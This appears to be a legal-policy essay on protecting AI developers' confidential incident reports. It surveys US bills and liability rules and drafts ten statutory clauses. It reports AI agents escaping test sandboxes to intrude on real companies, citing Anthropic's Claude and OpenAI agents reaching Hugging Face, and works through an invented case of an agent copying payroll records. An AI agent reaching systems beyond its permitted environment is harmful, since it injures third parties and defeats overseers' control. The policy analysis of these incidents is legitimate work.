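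In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called for "clearer frameworks and protections" for voluntary sharing. It did not draft these protections or propose a bar on using disclosures in enforcement. It argued that companies would share less if they feared regulatory penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage, and that taking part in a voluntary exchange should not trigger a duty to report.

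The companies already protect some of their disclosures to one another by contract. Under an agreement the members signed in March 2025, they exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and the recipient may use it only for listed safety and security purposes. If Google tells Meta about a way to defeat its safeguards, Meta may use the warning to repair its own models but not to win customers from Google. The association says the exchange has led to concrete improvements, though it gives no numbers. The contract does not bind prosecutors or injured customers, who could still subpoena what one member told another.

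The Frontier Model Forum thinks near misses are better reported through voluntary channels, because a broad duty to report would overwhelm officials with minor events. Moran would instead require reports of near misses that could have become serious. Because outsiders seldom notice near misses, companies have more reason to keep quiet about them than about accidents, so a voluntary channel would need to protect disclosures at least as much as a mandatory one.

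### Other bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a broader House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would make large developers publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an independent audit every year. It treats any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whereas California's law generally counts one only if someone dies or is injured. A new under secretary of commerce would receive the reports, according to the sponsors' summary (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

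State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and referrals from the under secretary. The sponsors also intend to override the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. Developers would no longer have to follow those states' reporting rules, but their reports to the federal government could still reach state attorneys general. Even if a report were kept confidential, an attorney general could use it as a lead in a consumer protection case. Preventing that would require a restriction on use that still applied after the report was shared, like the one in Moran's bill.

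The same commentary objects that the bill lets any member of the public use its confidential reporting channel but does not protect whistleblowers from dismissal. This also weakens developers' own incentive to report, because a company has more reason to report an incident if it thinks one of its engineers will.

A smaller bill would set up a voluntary system at NIST for reporting flaws in AI products. The House Science Committee's *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* summarises plans for common definitions, technical standards and a national database, but lists no legal protection for those who report. NIST cannot fine anyone, but the railways' experience suggests that this alone is not enough to persuade companies to report.

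Two more House proposals would restrict how the government uses what it learns. On 18 November, Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a board within CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks that involve AI. The board would have no power to regulate or punish. Its reviews "would not assign civil or criminal liability", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes a stronger rule, under which nobody would face liability based on the board's findings.

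The difference would matter to a company under investigation. A board that assigns no liability may still conclude that a developer ignored three warnings, and a plaintiff could try to put that conclusion before a jury. If the findings cannot be a basis for liability, she would have to prove the warnings herself, just as the families of crash victims must independently prove what the National Transportation Safety Board concluded. Either way, she could still seek the developer's own records. The board would examine only cyber incidents, so it would have had no reason to investigate Anthropic's visa applications.

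*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), proposed in the U.S. House by Representative Bob Latta of Ohio, would limit how the government can use notices from developers that agree to delay a dangerous model. Such agreements risk breaking antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. The amendment would exempt them if the developers gave written notice to the attorney general and the FTC, describing the risk and the planned delay. The notice, and any information derived from it that would reveal its substance, could be "used solely" to decide whether to seek an injunction against anticompetitive conduct. Both agencies would have to withhold it from FOIA requests.

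If two developers notified the FTC that their new models can help a novice make a pathogen, and that both would delay release for three months, the FTC could ask a court to stop the arrangement if it was really a way to keep prices high. But it could not use the notice to claim that one of the companies had deceived customers about safety. This strictly limits an agency that already investigates AI developers, although the amendment does not expressly prevent a private plaintiff from demanding a company's copy of the notice. In July Latta introduced a related bill in the House, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), with Moran, Obernolte and Trahan as fellow sponsors.

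### Asking agencies to hold back

In a quicker approach from the executive branch, the Super Intelligence Force urged federal agencies on 12 November to limit companies' liability over cyber incidents for 12 months. Reports differ on whether the relief would cover AI developers or only companies that attackers target with AI. The narrower reading would protect a hospital that an AI agent breaks into, but not a developer responsible for the agent, as OpenAI was when its agents broke into Hugging Face. CNA's account of the meeting fits this reading better because it described an effort to get critical industries to report vulnerabilities and attacks. A developer would be unwise to rely on the broader reading without written confirmation from the agency that might take action against it.

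Even confirmation would only partly protect a company that reports. A federal agency has wide discretion over which cases to bring, so it can decline to fine the company, but it cannot repeal the law that the company broke. State attorneys general enforce their own states' laws and do not take orders from the White House. An injured customer has her own claim, which a federal official cannot waive.

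The 12-month period is also shorter than the five years that federal agencies generally have to seek a civil penalty. A company that reported a breach in December 2026 could face a case over it in 2029, brought by officials who never agreed to the policy and who could use the report as evidence. The company could argue that it relied on the government's advice, but courts rarely hold the government to informal assurances.

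Voluntary restraint can work if companies have seen an agency practise it for long enough. Pilots have trusted the FAA's sanction waiver for decades, although it also lacks the force of law. The EIA's confidentiality policy lasted about a decade before the Justice Department's lawyers overrode it. The task force that made the one-year request was created in October and has no comparable record.

### Immunity in exchange for publication

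The federal RISE Act of 2025 would give developers immunity for their conduct rather than protect their disclosures. Its official title, listed in Congress Docket's *A bill to establish immunity from civil liability*, says the immunity is for "certain artificial intelligence developers". The bill covers AI that professionals use in fields such as medicine, law and finance, and developers would have to publish information about their models to qualify. Supporters can argue that a doctor who knows a system's limits is the right person to decide whether to trust it, and that her patient can still sue her.

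That argument is weaker if the doctor could not have found the error. Suppose a developer carelessly releases an update that misreads one type of scan, but its published description of the system's usual performance is still accurate. The doctor may have acted reasonably, so a patient whose tumour was missed could lose a case against her and have no claim against the developer. Regulators also learn little about particular incidents from general documentation, because a company can publish it before anything has gone wrong.

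Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI backs, similarly offers frontier developers immunity in exchange for publication. Supporters can argue that developers would know in advance what the law requires, and that anyone could read the published documents, unlike a confidential report to a state office. Critics of immunity reply that developers who don't have to pay for accidents have less reason to prevent them. Guerrero and Innes's findings on pollution give some support to critics of sweeping immunity, but not to critics of limited immunity.

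According to an unofficial summary by PolicyRisk, the FRONTIER Act would generally give the licensed auditors that assess developers immunity from lawsuits over harms connected with the models they assess. The exception is death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Without immunity, auditors may refuse the work, since one catastrophe could bankrupt them. But victims could rarely sue an auditor that overlooked a serious flaw, so the government would have to police careless audits by revoking licences.

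The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, published a model bill in July 2026 that takes the opposite approach. It would impose strict liability on developers, making them pay for harm they cause even if they took reasonable care. Supporters argue that developers should bear the cost because they choose how much risk to take and know the most about it. Opponents argue that strict liability punishes careful companies along with careless ones and may drive useful products off the market.

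Protecting safety reports would also harm plaintiffs much less under strict liability, because they would not need statements such as "we knew this in July" to prove carelessness. A plaintiff would still have to show that the model caused her injury, and for that she would need the logs.

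## One AI incident under five kinds of protection

An AI incident can raise questions under several laws at once. The invented example below shows which protections would help, though parts of it resemble real events in 2026.

On 1 March 2027 an engineer at a frontier developer in California writes to her manager that the machines used for hacking tests can reach the internet through a server that should block them. She thinks the repair would take two days. Her manager postpones it until after the next release. On 3 May an agent, told to break into a fictional company, uses that route to enter the payroll system of a real trucking company in Ohio and copies 4,000 employees' records. The developer finds the intrusion in its logs two days later. That week, biologists testing the unreleased model behind the agent find that it gives serious help with a biological weapon.

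Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a similar intrusion. Test machines that should have been offline had internet access, and Claude got into a company's database holding several hundred rows of production data. Neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew of the fault beforehand, whereas the engineer's message proves that the invented developer did.

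The trucking company would probably sue for negligence. It would have to show that the developer failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm, according to *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (Minnesota Lawyer, 2026). The message would help show that the harm was foreseeable, because it is a dated warning about the server the agent used. The developer could not excuse itself by proving that other laboratories isolate their tests just as badly. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that American courts ask what was reasonable, even where common practice falls short of it. It cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Many tugs had none, but the court found the owner at fault because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. The two-day repair would also have cost the developer little.

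A criminal case would be harder. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, prosecutors must show that the accused knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody told the agent to enter the trucking company. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, says in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) that he would not look to that law for such incidents. Another lawyer in the article, Elimu Kajunju, thinks that after several such incidents, developers can no longer plead ignorance. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) see a possible case for recklessness if a company disables safeguards on a test system connected to outside networks. They note that no court has decided how to judge intent when an AI system commits the intrusion.

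### What each protection would do

Suppose the developer reports both discoveries to a federal agency on 7 May, and Congress has applied one existing kind of protection to AI reports.

Under a purpose limit like the one in statistics law, officials could count the intrusion in an annual total, but they could not tell the trucking company about it, ask the developer to hold back the model, or warn other developers whose models may soon give the same help.

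A use bar like CIRCIA's would let officials give those warnings but stop them from using the report to fine the developer. A state attorney general could still subpoena the engineer's message, because she did not write it for the report. The bar would matter more for the biological finding, since there is no victim to complain and regulators would probably have no other source.

The agency would have to decide whether the violation was inadvertent before granting a sanction waiver like the FAA's. It could reasonably refuse the waiver, because the manager read the warning and chose to wait. The developer would then have given a full account without receiving the waiver. The biological finding would carry no penalty to waive, because a developer breaks no general law by discovering that its model is dangerous.

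A privilege like the one for patient safety would keep the developer's study of the failure out of the trucking company's lawsuit, but not the logs or the engineer's message. The privilege would matter for the biological finding only if someone later used the model in an attack and the victims sued. A public-records exemption like California's would stop a journalist from getting either report from the agency. The exemption is most useful for the biological finding, because a detailed account of what the model got right could help an attacker.

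Each column of the table shows what each party could do with the report if the developer had only that kind of protection. In every column, investigators and plaintiffs could still demand the logs and the engineer's message from the developer.

| | Purpose limit | Use bar | Sanction waiver | Privilege | Public-records exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving agency | Publish totals | Warn and respond, but not penalise | Order repairs, but not fine a developer that meets the conditions | Study it and give advice | Any use within its powers |
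| Other federal agencies | Nothing that identifies the developer | Respond to the threat, but not penalise | Any use | Almost nothing | Any use, once they have a copy |
| State attorneys general | Nothing | Nothing that leads to a penalty | Any use | Nothing | Any use, once they have a copy |
| Prosecutors | Prove that the developer lied in it | Follow leads, but not show it to a jury | Any use | Use it only if a judge finds that they cannot get the evidence elsewhere | Any use, once they have a copy |
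| Injured company | Demand the developer's own copy | Nothing | Demand it in discovery | Nothing | Demand it in discovery |
| The public | Read totals | Nothing through records requests | Request whatever FOIA does not exempt | Nothing through records requests | Nothing through records requests |

### What is different about AI

De-identification protects pilots, but it does not protect frontier AI developers because there are so few of them. If an agency announced that a developer's agent had entered a payroll system during a hacking test, a journalist could call every possible developer in a morning. The agency also needs to know which developer it was so that it can inspect the machines and check the repair.

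Totals are useful when no single company matters much, as with gasoline prices. But if one model can help someone build a biological weapon, officials need to know which model it is, when the developer plans to release it and how well the developer guards it against theft, none of which an annual total would include.

A capability finding matters in court mainly as proof of what the developer knew. Suppose the developer releases the model in September 2027 with a filter meant to block dangerous biological questions, and in 2028 someone gets around the filter and carries out an attack. The victims could use the May finding to show that the developer knew what the model could do and relied on the filter anyway. A competitor that had never run the test could say it did not know what its model could do. The victims might reply that a reasonable company would have tested, but they would have to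 prove it, so the developer that tested would be easier to sue.

Officials may also need to act at once, as they already have without a reporting law. In June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. A statistical agency could not pass on a report that might justify such an order.

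Outside firms often help run the tests. The environments in Anthropic's July incidents belonged to one such firm, Irregular, so a full report had to cover both companies' parts in the misconfiguration. If the law protects only the company that files the report, its partners have a reason to tell that company as little as possible.

### Clauses for a workable statute

None of the existing protections fits both disclosures, but a statute could combine parts of them. The following clauses are a draft and do not come from any bill.

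> *1. Scope.* A frontier developer shall report any control incident, control near miss, or finding that a model gives serious help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or major cyber attack. The developer may report any other danger from a model and receive the same protection.

The first two terms come from the federal guidance of October 2026, which defines a control incident as something an agent did without instructions. The developer in the example had told its agent to break into a company, so its lawyers might argue that the agent was following instructions. The second sentence of the clause lets the developer report the incident before arguing about whether it fits the definitions.

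Ortega (2025), in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, suggests a broader test. Before releasing a model, developers would write a structured argument that it does not threaten national security, and would then have to report any event that weakened a claim in that argument. The proposal covers only released models. If Congress had extended it to testing, the developer might have had to report the weak isolation in March.

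> *2. Recipient.* The developer shall report to a Safety Reports Office in the Department of Commerce. The Office may not impose penalties, and its staff may not work on any enforcement case against a developer whose reports they have read.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that developers report to an independent outside body, with a separate agency to investigate major incidents. Current arrangements are much closer to prosecutors. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that Emil Michael, the official designing the federal reporting process, is an under secretary of war. In November the Justice Department announced a task force to organise its criminal and civil cases involving AI. It is also the department's main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications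 of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The Office would also need strong security. Experts consulted for *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) warned that attackers might target the reporting system itself.

> *3. Use and derivative use.* No federal, state, tribal or local authority may use a report, or evidence found through it, to penalise or prosecute the developer, its employees or anyone who helped run the test. The authority must prove that its evidence came from an independent source. Injured parties, employees and officials who have not seen the report are independent sources.

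A looser ban on derivative use might let an investigator use a developer's notice to decide which logs to demand. Representative Bob Latta's amendment on delayed models (House Rules Committee, 2026), for example, covers derived information only if it would reveal the substance of the notice.

The last sentence of the clause keeps the bar from protecting too much. Ohio's attorney general could still act on a complaint from the trucking company and demand the logs and the engineer's message. As under CIRCIA, the bar would mainly protect reports of things that outsiders never see, such as near misses and capability findings.

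> *4. State law and private suits.* A report to the Office satisfies any state law that requires a report of the same event. No court may admit the report or the developer's copy of it, or order anyone to produce either. This Act does not protect records that the developer did not create solely for the report, and it does not limit anyone's right to sue. The developer shall keep records of the event for five years. If it does not, a court may release the factual part of the report.

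With the first sentence, the developer would not have to give California, New York or Illinois an unprotected copy. A state official's promise would be a poor substitute, because a new attorney general need not honour a predecessor's assurance. Democrats won new attorney general offices in Ohio and four other states in November 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

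The five-year period matches the usual time limit for federal civil penalties. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires companies to keep logs for only six months, and that a slow attack on an agent may take longer than that to discover.

> *5. Victim notification.* Within 72 hours of identifying anyone whom its model has harmed, or whose system its model has entered, the developer shall tell them what the model did, when, and what it reached. If the developer cannot contact them, the Office shall do so. Recipients may use the notice in any proceeding.

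Two of the three companies whose systems Claude entered did not notice the intrusion until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account. Without a notice, the trucking company might never learn of the intrusion, and its 4,000 employees would not know to watch their bank accounts.

> *6. Deadline.* The developer shall report within 72 hours of when it knew or should have known of the event, and within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It shall correct and add to the report as it learns more, and these changes shall have the same protection as the original report. The attorney general may seek up to $2 million for each day of delay and may use the report to prove that the report was late.

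Developers have often disclosed agents' escapes weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The words "should have known" prevent a developer from gaining time by monitoring its models badly. The daily penalty comes from Representative Moran's bill and is large enough to make failing to disclose expensive.

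Developers also need to be able to revise a report. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also involved internet access. Anthropic found these in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. A developer that feared losing its protection over an incomplete first report might delay reporting until it was certain.

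> *7. Duty to fix.* Within 30 days the developer shall give the Office a dated plan to remove the cause of the danger, and shall later prove that it has carried out the plan. The Office may require changes and may tell other developers what went wrong.

The developer in the example would have to repair the server and check every route to the internet before each test. After its own incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Ortega would let the government require such improvements of all relevant developers. The biological finding has no faulty part to replace, so the plan would have to show that the safeguards work before the developer releases the model.

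> *8. Loss of protection.* A developer loses the protection of this Act for an event if it hid the event, destroyed records of it, lied to the Office, kept running a system it knew was causing harm, or had already promised to remove the same cause. People who caused the harm deliberately have no protection.

The developer would keep its protection even though the manager had ignored the engineer, but would lose it if the company told the Office that nobody had foreseen the problem. Congress should not withdraw protection whenever a company has ignored a warning. Staff have usually warned about something before a serious failure, so the companies with the most to report would stay silent. Managers might also discourage engineers from putting warnings in writing.

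> *9. Emergency override.* If a report shows an imminent danger of mass casualties, the secretary of commerce may warn anyone at risk and may order the developer to stop or restrict the model for up to seven days. A longer order requires a federal judge. Nobody may use the order to penalise the developer for the event.

Two proposals give this power to different people. Under a draft that Anthropic showed lawmakers in October, as CNA relayed from Politico, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The danger would have to be imminent and threaten more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for refusal, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing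 An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. A judge may take too long when an attacker is already using a model, but an official acting alone could use shutdowns as punishment. Under the seven-day limit, the official can act first but then needs outside approval. In the example, the developer has not released the model, so the secretary might only need to delay the release.

> *10. Protection after expiry.* Every report that a developer files while this Act is in force remains protected even if the Act expires. The developer may sue the United States for damages if an official unlawfully discloses or uses the report. The Office shall delete the developer's name from the report five years after the developer completes the repair.

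A later Congress could repeal this clause, and even without a repeal, the clause would not stop a committee from demanding reports. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Lau and colleagues report that when a user of the social network X suggested televised trials of technology executives, Senator Ed Markey joked that his party would have to "plant new forests" for its subpoenas. After five years the Office would no longer have the name to hand over, although a committee could still ask the developer.

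### Three objections

A developer could not protect the engineer's message by attaching it to the report. Clause 4 rules this out because she wrote the message two months before the report and for a different reason. Critics could say that developers would use reports to shield damaging facts, and attaching an existing document is the crudest way to do so. Some hospitals did much the same when they kept legally required records only in their safety systems.

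A subtler developer could send the Office 400 pages describing every weakness in its test systems. Whenever a regulator later found one of those weaknesses, the developer would say the lead came from the report, and the regulator would have to prove otherwise. The Office could limit this tactic by keeping reports away from enforcement staff and recording who reads them. Regulators would still lose some cases, mostly those in which only the developer knew of the problem and nobody complained, but they would probably not have learned of those problems without the report.

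The second objection is that victims lose evidence. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants lawsuits, not new rules, to keep AI safe, which strengthens this objection. Hoefer argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from a shared factual record, but a privilege gives the government a fuller record than the plaintiff.

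The trucking company would lose the developer's analysis of the failure. It would still have the notice, the logs and the engineer's message, and the message is better proof of foreseeability than anything the developer would write afterward. The company would be worse off if the engineer had given her warning aloud, because the report might then be the only document that mentioned it. The company would have to find her and question her under oath, perhaps years later. Congress could reduce this loss by requiring the notice to name the people responsible for the system that failed.

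Finally, critics could say that the draft weakens deterrence. Cohen and colleagues note that in June 2026 President Trump ordered the attorney general to prioritize hacking cases that involve AI. Under the draft, prosecutors would lose what may be their most useful document. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that accounts of the Hugging Face breach would read like an indictment with a confession attached if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent".

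But the draft leaves the developer's largest costs in place. The trucking company could recover its full losses, whereas the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what nuclear operators pay after an accident. The developer would also have to pay for the repair. It would mainly escape a fine, which is already a weak deterrent for events that nobody else notices. If California had a 2% chance of discovering a near miss and then imposed its maximum fine of $1 million, the expected fine would be $20,000.

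Deterrence would suffer most when officials were close to discovering the problem themselves, because an early report could complicate their case. Officials could protect the case by dating and sealing the evidence they already had. Oliver North's prosecutors did this and still lost on appeal, but his testimony was televised, whereas few witnesses would have read a confidential report to the Office.
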